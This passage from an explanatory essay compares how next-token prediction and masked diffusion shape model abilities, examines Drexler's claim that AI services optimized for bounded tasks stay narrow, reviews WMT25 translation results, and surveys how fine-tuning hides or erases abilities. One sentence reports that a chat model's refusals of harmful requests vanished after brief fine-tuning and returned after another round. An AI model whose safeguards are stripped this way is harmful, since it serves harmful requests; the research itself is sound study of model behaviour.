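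The multiples also depend on how researchers score a diffusion model. The usual method gives only an upper limit on the loss. With that method, the multiple for full masked diffusion was 17.8, close to the 16 that an earlier study reported. Scoring the same models in the order they actually fill in blanks reduced it to 12.8.

The objectives ranked in the same order by average accuracy on eight tests as by loss, apart from small differences at the two lowest budgets. The form of the loss therefore affects how much a model learns on a limited budget. If the quantization model is right, a model trained with the less efficient objective would learn fewer of the rare skills.

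The ranking can reverse when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, but varied how many of those tokens were distinct. The diffusion models performed better when a small set of text was repeated many times, while the next-token models performed better when nearly all the text was new. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens performed about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a similar reversal.

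Ni and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the number of exercises that one text provides. A text of n tokens gives a next-token model only n starting sections to continue, but there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which tokens to hide. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) credits the random hiding of tokens rather than the diffusion objective itself, and reports that next-token models do as well or better with comparable randomness and a penalty on large parameters. Ni and colleagues also added noise to next-token training and found that it helped but did not close the gap. A developer can hide input tokens at random without changing the loss, so the two papers disagree about whether the loss is responsible.

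### Video generators

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested whether something similar happens outside text. They studied Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an eight-second video from a starting image and a written instruction. It learned from web-scale data with a generative objective. They asked it to do tasks such as outlining objects, removing backgrounds and moving a red circle through a maze, and analysed 18,384 videos. They report that Veo 3 had not trained on most of these tasks, with the exception of removing noise from an image, which is close to the usual training objective for diffusion models.

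Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid at least once in ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. It separated the objects in simple pictures with an overlap score of 0.74 out of 1, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana. It was still worse than specialized systems; on edge detection, for example, it scored 0.77 and the best dedicated model scored 0.90. Veo 3's scores for object separation and edge detection are also the best of ten attempts, so they overestimate what a user would get from one.

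The experiment does not hold the data fixed, because nobody trained a next-token model on Veo's videos for comparison. The two versions of Veo may also differ in many ways. The results do suggest that broad abilities are not limited to next-token prediction or to text. But the service also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before passing it on, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model, could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation task from the image alone.

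Some of Veo's quirks probably come from its data. It separated objects better when the instruction asked for a green background (a score of 0.74) than for a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this is because green screens are common in video production.

### Completing poems backwards

A next-token model learns to predict a line of verse from the line before it, but gets little training in the reverse. Nie, Zhu and colleagues took 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems and asked fine-tuned models for either the next line or the previous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% of the next lines right but only 34.3% of the previous ones. LLaDA's scores were closer together, at 48.8% and 42.4%.

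LLaDA's scores are more even mostly because it was much worse at finding the next line. Qwen2.5 7B found 75.9% of the next lines and 38.0% of the previous ones, and LLaDA beat it on previous lines by only 4.4 percentage points. The models also trained on different data. Even so, the large drop in both next-token models is what one would expect from training in a single direction.

### The star-graph task

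*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gave reasons to expect that next-token training would teach a model to prepare for later tokens. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a simple task where this training fails to do so. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths of numbered points lead out from a central numbered point.

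Suppose a star has two paths, 7 → 12 → 40 → 31 and 7 → 5 → 66 → 18. The model receives the links in random order, such as "5 to 66" and "40 to 31", followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 31. It has to write "7, 12, 40, 31". The simplest method is to work backwards from the goal, since only one link leads to 31, only one to 40, and so on. The model has to do all of this before it writes 12.

Next-token training usually gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each position, even if it would have chosen different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It lets the model learn the task badly, in the following way:

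1. To predict 40, the model has the correct previous point, 12. It only needs to find the link that begins with 12 and copy the other end.
2. The same trick predicts 31 from 40. It requires no planning, so the model learns it quickly.
3. The loss on these later points then falls almost to zero, so they no longer push the model to learn the backward method.
4. The only remaining training signal comes from the first choice, between 12 and 5. The trick fails there because two links begin with 7.
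5. To make that choice correctly, the model has to carry out every backward step correctly. Getting some of them right earns nothing, so training has no gradual route to the solution.

A model that picks the first branch at random and copies the rest has a log loss of 1 bit per path with two branches, or 2.3 bits with five. All of this loss is avoidable, because the correct answer is certain. An ideal next-token predictor would solve every star, so the failure comes from how training searches for the minimum rather than from the minimum itself.

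Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 stars at a time: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 with 36 layers, and a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. They tested each on new stars of the same shape. Accuracy was close to one divided by the number of branches, which is what choosing a branch at random would give. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were the stars with 20 branches, which the models had trouble learning at all.

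They then removed the shortcut by replacing the correct earlier points with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of links alone. In another experiment, they kept ordinary next-token training but wrote the paths backwards, from goal to start. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy.

| Star | Next-token training | Whole path at once | Next-token, path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
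| 2 branches, 5 points per path | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 branches, 20 points per path | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 branches, 5 points per path | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 branches, 5 points per path | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 branches, 5 points per path | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When trained to predict the whole path, GPT-2 solved four of six kinds of star, the small transformer solved one, and Mamba solved none. Where this training worked, it worked almost perfectly. On the one star whose training progress was plotted, GPT-2 learned the points nearest the goal first, as it would if it had found the backward method. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same task, also notes that predicting the whole path did not work consistently.

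The last column shows the effect of reversing the paths, which changed the order of the tokens in the data but left the loss unchanged. This repaired the failure more reliably than the new objective did, so whether next-token prediction can teach a task depends partly on how people write the task down. Bachmann and Nagarajan grant that a model might also learn the original version if its pretraining had included the right intermediate steps, although GPT-2's pretraining didn't help it here.

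These results also bear on LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. But in the star task, the small transformer stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 points once it had the correct first step, so its errors came from choosing that step and had almost nothing to do with accumulation.

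### Tasks with many correct answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four tasks that, unlike a star with its one correct path, require a model to produce many different correct answers. The tasks are meant as a loose analogue of creative work. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes it has to think of the punchline before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

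In the simplest task, a hidden graph connects parents to their children, and each training example is a triplet of two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to generate new triplets. As in the riddle, the parent comes last but determines what comes before it. A model's score is the share of its outputs that are correct, different from one another, and absent from the training data. If 100 outputs include 30 copies of training examples, 20 incorrect triplets, 10 repeats and 40 different correct triplets that are new, the score is 0.4.

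Nagarajan and colleagues report that diffusion models and models trained to predict several tokens at once scored higher than next-token models and copied less from the training data. Next-token training still worked on these tasks, though less well, whereas it failed completely on stars. The weakness is also harder to repair by rearranging the data. Writing the parent first should help with the triplets, but the researchers argue that some of their other tasks, such as generating triangles of three linked points, have no order that suits next-token training.

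They also got varied output without changing the objective. During training they put a random string before each example, and at test time they gave the model a new random string for each answer. The model then produced varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token. A lack of variety in a next-token model may therefore come partly from how people add randomness.

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the variety of ordinary prose from a next-token model and a masked diffusion model. Both were trained on the same 50 million tokens of TinyStories for the same number of steps, and the comparison used 1,000 generated samples. The next-token stories were fluent, but 99.8% of them began with the same word. Of the diffusion stories, 93.4% had a unique five-word opening, but some had grammatical errors. It isn't clear which model was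 more accurate, because if nearly all the training stories begin with the same word, the repetitive openings match the data better. The models were also compared at different stages of learning, since the next-token model had begun to overfit before training ended, while the diffusion model was still improving.

### GPT-4 and unlikely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of next-token prediction in finished commercial models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

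GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it reversed the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a 13-letter shift, it was right 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

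The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-letter shift, which is common on the internet. It decoded a 12-letter shift of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A 12-letter shift is no harder in principle, but it is less than a hundredth as common in internet text. The wrong answer is fluent English, which is typical of a system that fills gaps in its decoding with plausible text.

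McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to next-word prediction over internet text, but their tests do not separate the effect of the loss from that of the training distribution. The difference between the ciphers comes from how often each one appears in the data, so it might well occur with another loss. The preference for likely sentences depends more on the loss, but masked diffusion also trains a model to match the distribution of text, so I expect it to produce a similar preference. Giving the same ciphers to LLaDA and to a next-token model trained on its data would help settle this.

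The figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe a 2023 version of GPT-4, and developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. A model that works through a cipher one letter at a time may rely less on guessing a plausible sentence.

### Losses that leave out part of the data

Next-token prediction and masked diffusion both score a model on all the content of its training text, which probably explains much of the similarity in their abilities. A loss that scores only part of the content can make a model narrow even when the data are broad. The supervised translation loss described earlier scores only the French part of each string. A loss that scored only the model's guess at the language of each web page would use even less, and would teach the model very little arithmetic from a corpus full of it.

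There is reasonable evidence that, among losses that cover all the content, the choice of loss affects the kinds of errors a model makes more than the range of its abilities. LLaDA and its next-token counterparts could do the same kinds of tasks after training on the same data, but next-token models have particular trouble with reversed poems and with plans that depend on a later token. The evidence is weaker for very large models, because the matched comparisons stop at 10²³ operations. The claim also doesn't cover how much compute each loss needs. A developer with a fixed compute budget may get a less capable model from masked diffusion because it learns more slowly.

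The star graphs are the hardest case for the claim, since next-token training left those models unable to choose the right path. This failure matters little if few real tasks have the same structure, but if many do, the loss also limits the range of abilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that writing stories is one such task, because an author often has to plan the resolution before writing the conflict. They concede that this would not be straightforward to test.

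## What did the AI-services proposal claim about bounded tasks, and where does the claim hold?

A loss that ignores part of the data can narrow a model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the much larger claim that optimizing a system for a bounded task will produce a system that can do little else. He expected this to hold even for systems far more capable than people.

### Comprehensive AI Services

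Much of the writing on AI risk before 2019 assumed that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals and the ability to learn almost anything. Drexler proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. An AI service performs a defined task with bounded resources and delivers a result, such as a translated document or a transcript of a recording. Companies were already selling AI in this form, and Drexler expected the range of services to grow until together they could do anything people wanted done.

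The most important service in the proposal is developing new services. If no existing system can do a task, the development services build one that can. The whole collection is then generally intelligent, and no single part needs to be. Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research, but through many tools that improve one another's components, without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler warns that AI services could help bad actors, or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he does not claim that a world of such services would be safe. His claim about bounded tasks concerns only what a single service can do besides its job. It is also partly a recommendation, because he offers CAIS both as a description of how the industry works and as a safer way to proceed.

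### Why optimization might remove unused abilities

Drexler argues that optimizing an AI system harder for a bounded task makes it more predictable and less capable of other tasks. People who worry about AI often treat optimization as a source of danger because they expect it to make a system more capable and less predictable. Drexler compares a well-optimized system to a competitive race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers. In the same way, he writes, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path".

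His argument runs through several parts of the report. Put together, it has these steps:

1. A service has a bounded task, with an objective that covers a limited area, period and range of outcomes.
2. Every ability uses resources, such as model capacity, training time and computation at run time.
3. The developer's objective counts those resources as a cost.
4. An ability that the task doesn't call for adds to the cost and contributes no value.
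5. Strong optimization therefore leaves that ability out, and stronger optimization does so more reliably.

Drexler gives no formula, but a simple one captures the steps. Let Q be the quality of the service's work, R the resources it uses, and λ the weight that the developer gives to resources. The developer looks for the system with the highest value of

J = Q − λR

An ability that raises quality by ΔQ and uses extra resources ΔR is worth having only if ΔQ > λΔR. Suppose λ is one quality point per billion parameters. For a translator, knowledge of chemistry and skill at chess each take up 100 million parameters, which lowers J by 0.1. Chemistry improves the translations by 0.3 points, so adding it raises J by 0.2 overall. Chess doesn't improve them, so the best translator has the knowledge of chemistry but not the skill at chess.

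If λ is zero, however, removing chess does not raise J, so there is no pressure to remove it. The pressure is also negligible when ΔR is tiny, which happens if an off-task ability uses parts that the task already needs. A translator that already uses 100 million parameters for chemistry might need only another 100,000 to answer chemistry questions. Leaving those out would raise J by 0.0001 points, which is too little to affect any realistic training process. The comparison with race cars and buses makes the argument look stronger than it is, because adding seats makes a vehicle heavier and slower, whereas two skills in a neural network can share most of their parameters.

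In his most careful statement, Drexler says that a service might perform unknown tasks, but that these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This allows a service to have irrelevant abilities if they take few resources. Only his examples suggest that a translation service would be able to translate and do nothing else.

Log loss has no term for resource use, so the penalty has to enter training some other way. Developers usually account for resource use when they choose a model's size or compress it afterwards. Within a model of fixed size, abilities compete for capacity, but an unused ability hurts performance only if capacity is short. Drexler points out that λ need not match market prices, so a developer could deliberately set it high to discourage unwanted modelling and planning. He jokes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about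 world domination". That may be true of components trained with a high λ, but a developer who charges customers for extra ability has a reason to choose a low one.

### Absent information and absent abilities

Drexler also argues from the training data, and this argument doesn't depend on cost. Engineers may not understand how a network represents information, but they can know what information went into it. Information that is missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. A system can infer some information it wasn't given, but only within limits. For example, no amount of reasoning from physics would produce a Wikipedia article if the system had never been given any language. Drexler concludes that abilities far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translator.

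The part of the claim about information has good support. Evo 2, the DNA model, did badly on the virus families that its developers had left out of its training data. Drexler notes that the limit also applies to groups of services, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

The part about abilities is harder to assess, because a model can acquire abilities that none of its training examples display. Raventós and colleagues' transformers solved regression problems that were missing from their training pool, and GPT-3 solved some anagrams although its training text contained few puzzles of that kind. But these problems closely resembled things in the data. Drexler's claim covers only abilities that are far from the task, as writing a sonnet would be for Othello-GPT, and it looks right for models trained on narrow data.

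He fails to say how distance should be measured. Theorem proving is plainly far from the work of a system trained only on photographs. But web text includes theorems, descriptions of photographs and driving directions, so hardly anything that people write about is far from the training of a model that learned from it.

Drexler also suggests keeping a system from developing an ability by giving it a tool that does the same job. If the tool is efficient and available throughout training, the system has little to gain from learning the ability itself. A model that always had a calculator, for example, might never learn long division, and engineers could see when it used the calculator. Chatbots, though, usually learn arithmetic from text during pretraining and get a calculator later.

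### A function from string to string

Drexler's main example of a bounded service is machine translation. He chose it because good translation seems to need knowledge without any clear limit. A system that can translate any text has to handle sports, cultural references, human motives and technical subjects, and he expected strong incentives to give these systems more of this knowledge. He did not think this was dangerous, because however much a system knows, it takes in one piece of text and returns another. He describes it as a function of type string → string, where a string is a sequence of characters.

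A chatbot is also a function from string to string, as is a program that returns its input in capital letters. The type specifies the form of the input and output but not the relation between them, and a user can ask for a poem, a contract or a computer program in a string.

A function from strings to strings, taken alone, keeps no memory between calls and has no effect except the text it returns. Drexler relies on these limits when he calls translation an episodic task. But a programmer can easily remove them with a short loop that runs the returned text as commands and feeds the results back in as the next input. Each call still goes from string to string, but the loop can act on the outside world for as long as it runs.

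Drexler credits the translator's focus to its training as well as its type, and the systems he describes show how training could produce that focus. Google trained its translator on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A later version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, and did almost as well as separate models for each pair. The training sentences could be about anything, but the task was narrow because the output was always a translation of the input. If a user had typed "What is the capital of France?", an ideal system of this kind would have returned the same question in another language.

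Web text is broad in both ways, since a question on a web page might come before an answer, a joke, a translation or another question. So it was the sentence pairs that restricted Google's translator to translation. A developer who replaces them with web pages loses that restriction, even though the type stays the same.

In Section 21.9 of his report, Drexler observes that nobody has to specify formally what it means to translate, because the training data, the objective, the resource limits and the measures of efficiency implicitly define the scope of the task. By that criterion, a chatbot's task is close to everything, even when a company uses it only to answer questions about electricity bills. The chatbot's training data contains nearly every task that people do in writing, its pretraining objective rewards predicting all of that data, and its developers spend heavily on resources because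 customers pay for ability.

### When few abilities are off-task

Whether a language model's ability is off-task depends on whether the task is predicting the training text or doing the finished system's job. Abilities in chess, tax law and French all reduce the loss on a web corpus, so they are all on-task during pretraining, even if the developer intends to sell a translator.

A tight budget still removes abilities from such a model, but it selects them differently. In the terms of the quantization model, a skill that helps with a fraction p of predictions, saves d bits each time and takes up C parameters is worth its space when

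p · d > λC

The inequality includes the skill's frequency in the data but not the developer's intended service. If a developer wanted an English–Icelandic translator and shrank a web-text model to fit the budget, the model would therefore probably lose its Icelandic before its knowledge of football.

Drexler's conclusion is most likely to hold when the developer restricts both the data and the task, and when unused abilities make the model more expensive to run. Restricting the data rules out distant abilities, such as poetry in a chess model. The added expense helps limit related abilities that a model might otherwise learn from the data by accident. Google's early translators met all of these conditions reasonably well. They had to run cheaply for a huge number of users, and their training examples showed only one way to get from input to output. A model that starts from web text fails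 the data condition, which leaves only the expense of unused abilities to keep it narrow.

### General models against dedicated translators

Translation has become a natural experiment, because companies now offer it through both dedicated engines and general-purpose large language models (LLMs). The annual Conference on Machine Translation (MT), known as WMT, tests both on the same new texts. The findings of its 2024 task were subtitled "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet", according to the references of the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025).

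*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. It compared 36 systems from competing teams and 24 that the organizers added, including 20 general or translation-oriented language models, three online translation services, and NLLB, a model that Meta built only for translation. People judged the translations for 15 language pairs, usually by marking each error and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100.

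Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, won in 14 of the 15 language pairs. The table lists some of the systems and the best rank each achieved in any pair. A range such as 1–3 means that the judgments did not clearly separate a system from its neighbours.

| System | Kind of system | Best rank | Language pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 1 | Many |
| GPT-4.1 | General model | 1–3 | Czech to Ukrainian |
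| Algharb | General model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to translate | 1 | English to Chinese |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | General model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to translate | 1–3 | English to Korean |
| ONLINE-B | Online translation service | 3–4 | English to Serbian |
| NLLB | Translation-only model with 3.3 billion parameters | 8–10 | English to Bhojpuri |

Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, concludes that commercial translation engines scored below large language models on every task. Dranch works in the translation industry and co-authored the findings. His conclusion is right about the best language models, but the online service ONLINE-B placed third or fourth in Serbian, ahead of several others. WMT hides the names of the online services, so readers can't tell whether ONLINE-B itself contains a language model.

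The most general system has not always led. Dranch counts Anthropic's Claude and Unbabel's Tower, a language model adapted for translation, among the previous year's winners. In 2025 the Tower models ranked no higher than sixth in any language pair. The organizers gave every language model the same plain instructions, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that this may disadvantage models like Tower, which were tuned for particular instructions.

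The ranking measures only quality, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that translating the main test set cost about $251 with Gemini, partly because it wrote out long reasoning first, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1 and $2 for a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They give no figure for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it is about the same size as the Qwen model. A company with millions of pages to translate might well prefer Shy-hunyuan-MT to Gemini, as Drexler's argument about cost implies.

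The evidence is less clear on how much quality that company would give up. Automatic scoring programs placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower than the best systems. The organizers conclude that the automatic scores are biased. They also note that some teams trained with one of the scoring methods as a reward, though they do not say that this team did.

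How teams built their dedicated translators matters more for Drexler's claim than who won. Almost none of the teams started from scratch. According to Kocmi and colleagues, teams built 23 entries by further training a pretrained language model, most often Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma, and another eight by using a model with no extra training. A Charles University team did train two small translators from scratch, each with under a billion parameters, but neither has a rank in the human evaluation.

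This supports one part of Drexler's account and weakens another. He was right that better translation would require wider knowledge of the world. But the practical way to get that knowledge was pretraining on general text, which also trains abilities unrelated to translation. The 2025 winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can attempt path planning, which Drexler had picked as something an efficient translator would never do. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked it to find its way through mazes and plan a robot's route, it did not do so reliably, but a translator trained on sentence pairs could not have attempted the task.

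One result fits his argument about missing information. The best system's translations from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored an average of 11.5 out of 100. For every other language pair scored on the same scale, the best system averaged at least 82. Judges in different languages may apply different standards, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Maasai probably scored so low because very little Maasai text exists for a model to learn from, and a model's breadth in other subjects does not make up for that.

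WMT tests only translation, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned systems kept the other abilities of the models they came from. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase those abilities.

### Shared faculties

Some readers saw the weak point in the argument before general language models had been shown to work well. Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything. For example, he imagined a system trained on court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do.

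But he doubted that the services would remain separate. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of the things they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system, and more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks quickly, without repeated retraining. In the formula above, shared faculties make ΔR small, so optimizing for cost gives little reason to remove an extra ability and may even favour a single system with many.

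Ngo's main objection was that it is hard to ensure powerful services are safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it. He could not see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

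Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection about scale in 2019. When data, computing power and model capacity are limited, a set of specialized parts tends to work best. With enough of all three, he expected a single system trained on the whole task to do better at it. He thought services would come first and more integrated systems would gradually replace them. He added that integration would weaken one of Drexler's safeguards, because engineers would find it harder to say what information each part lacked.

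Drexler replied that a wide range of tasks does not form one problem that a single system could be trained on end to end. He also thought fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so handling them in separate modules would lose little. Shah suspected the connections look sparse only because human minds are limited.

Next-token prediction largely answers the first half of that reply, because it trains one model with one loss on text about both organic synthesis and ancient Greek. The experiments on task diversity suggest that whether learning one subject helps the model learn the other depends on how much structure they share. But developers don't need the subjects to help each other much, since a single training run can teach both.

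### The cost of training once

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that the report had neglected foundation models, which are large models that a company trains once on general data and then adapts to many uses. He had the impression from CAIS that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, using as little computation as the task allowed. He thought this would be extremely wasteful once a capable model cost a great deal to train.

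He illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a company can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

This changes the step in Drexler's argument that treats unused ability as a cost. Chess may be useless to a translation service, but the company pays for it only once, as part of a model that also supports services where it is useful. The company still pays to run a larger model than the task needs, and Barnett thinks this will still push companies to specialize. After fine-tuning, they will want to compress a model as far as they can without making it worse at its task, and he expects translation to need much less computation than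 managing a company. If so, the pressure Drexler described applies later, to the copy a company deploys, and the general model still exists.

Drexler considered the possibility that general intelligence would require open-ended training and would produce an opaque, risky system. He suggested that developers could then use that system to build compact ones with the skills they wanted but without the information and goals that make an agent dangerous. He expected that extracting a skill from a trained system would sometimes be easier than learning it from experience. Companies now do something similar when they train small models on the output of large ones. The claim that the compact systems lack certain abilities then depends on what the extraction leaves out, which experiments would have to test.

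Barnett also noted a safety risk if most services are derived from a few foundation models, since a fault in one model could appear in services throughout the economy. Drexler had hoped that varied systems, with different knowledge and competing objectives, would check one another's work, but systems derived from the same model may share its mistakes. On the other hand, Barnett pointed out that a small number of developers is easier to control.

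### Drexler's revision in 2023

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section and judged that its abstract model still fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Still, he wrote that "generality facilitates specialization," since companies adapted this technology to particular roles through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts.

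He conceded more on other subjects. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a collection of services. He wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, because they showed how a single system could have very broad abilities. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He also worried that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

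He conceded less about bounded tasks. He saw the effort to make language models smaller and cheaper as an example of the optimization he had described, and he considered their current uses consistent with his account of bounded abilities. For translation and similar services, he said that fine-tuning, human feedback and prompting help keep a model on its task, though he described the resulting focus as "flawed, but bounded".

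Cheaper models are weak evidence for his original argument, because a smaller chatbot is still a general-purpose system. The argument needs evidence that off-task abilities disappear faster than useful ones, and a reduction in size alone does not show that. Current uses of language models are consistent with his account only if it concerns what a service normally does. In 2019 he made the stronger claim that a translator would have no ability to guide a vehicle. A company that prompts a general model to translate directs it away from such abilities but does not remove them.

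The difference matters when someone wants to use the system for something else. A user can't talk a translator trained on sentence pairs into writing a computer virus, and a thief who copied its parameters would have only a translator. Prompting a general model to translate doesn't guarantee either limit. In 2015, Drexler had discussed a more direct restriction, limiting what a system knows, but he noted in the 2019 report that some tasks, such as translation, may need broad and integrated knowledge of the human world.

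## Does training a broad model on a narrow task make it narrow?

Companies now build most AI services by adapting a broadly trained model, often by fine-tuning it on examples of one task. The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model does on those examples, so it doesn't determine whether the model keeps its other abilities, loses them, or starts to use them differently. Researchers have observed all three outcomes.

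### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

Suppose a model can count the a's in a string of letters, and a developer fine-tunes it to count the b's. If it then stops reporting the number of a's, it may have lost the ability to count them, or it may still count them internally but use the result differently. Jain, Kirk and colleagues investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some from short programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

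In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. If that amount was 3, a model could give the right answer by counting the a's and adding 3. Fine-tuning rarely altered the old ability and usually added a small step on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". Deleting a few weights or neurons, or training briefly on the original task, often restored the old behaviour.

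These results rely on a definition of ability that doesn't require the model to display it. Jain and colleagues count a model as having an ability f over a stated range of inputs if, for every input x in that range, some layer l satisfies

Readₗ(M(x)) = f(x)

M(x) is the model's internal activity on x, and Readₗ is a simple linear read-out from layer l. The range matters because a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers, for example, can't add larger ones. Under this definition, a model that counts the a's internally but never reports the total still has the ability. Jain and colleagues describe the definition as idealized. It would be much harder to apply to a skill like translating French, which has no single correct output.

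In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The model from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the model from the end of the second fine-tuning scored 96%. The model had kept almost all of the facts but no longer used them to answer the old questions. They call this "spurious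 forgetting". They saw a similar pattern in a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, which disappeared after brief fine-tuning and came back after another brief round.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

Fine-tuning can also erase facts, and a model may lose some facts while still storing others that it no longer outputs. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated the two effects. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the answers for A came from one half of the list of possible answers and the answers for B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from B's half.

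The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although none of those facts reappeared in training. The explanation concerns the scores that the model gives to possible answers before it converts them to probabilities. For each old fact, the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning has two parts:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

The common part, c(t), is the same for all the facts in A about the same attribute, while v(t) is specific to each fact. Suppose that for one person in A the correct answer, Boston, scores 6. Denver, from the same half of the list, scores 3, and Paris, from the other half, scores 4. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the score of every city in Paris's half, Paris scores 7 and the model answers "Paris". But Boston still scores 3 more than Denver, so the information about this person is intact.

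When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which comes from v(t) gradually damaging individual facts. The common part shrinks during training because the network keeps its internal activity at a fixed overall size. A large common shift therefore leaves little room for the details that distinguish one new fact from another, so training reduces the shift as the model learns those facts.

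They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with ordinary pretraining. When the new facts were about invented people, its recall of old facts dropped and then recovered. When the new facts were about the makers of real products, recall kept falling throughout training. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, which shows that a steadily falling score can be mostly a loss of access rather than erasure. The experiment covers only one fairly small model and only factual recall.

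### Testing whether an ability is missing

A low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is gone. The easiest test is to change the prompt. If the new prompt produces the ability, the model still has it, but if it doesn't, another prompt might. Examining the model's internal activity can reveal information that never reaches the output, although the model may be unable to use some of that information.

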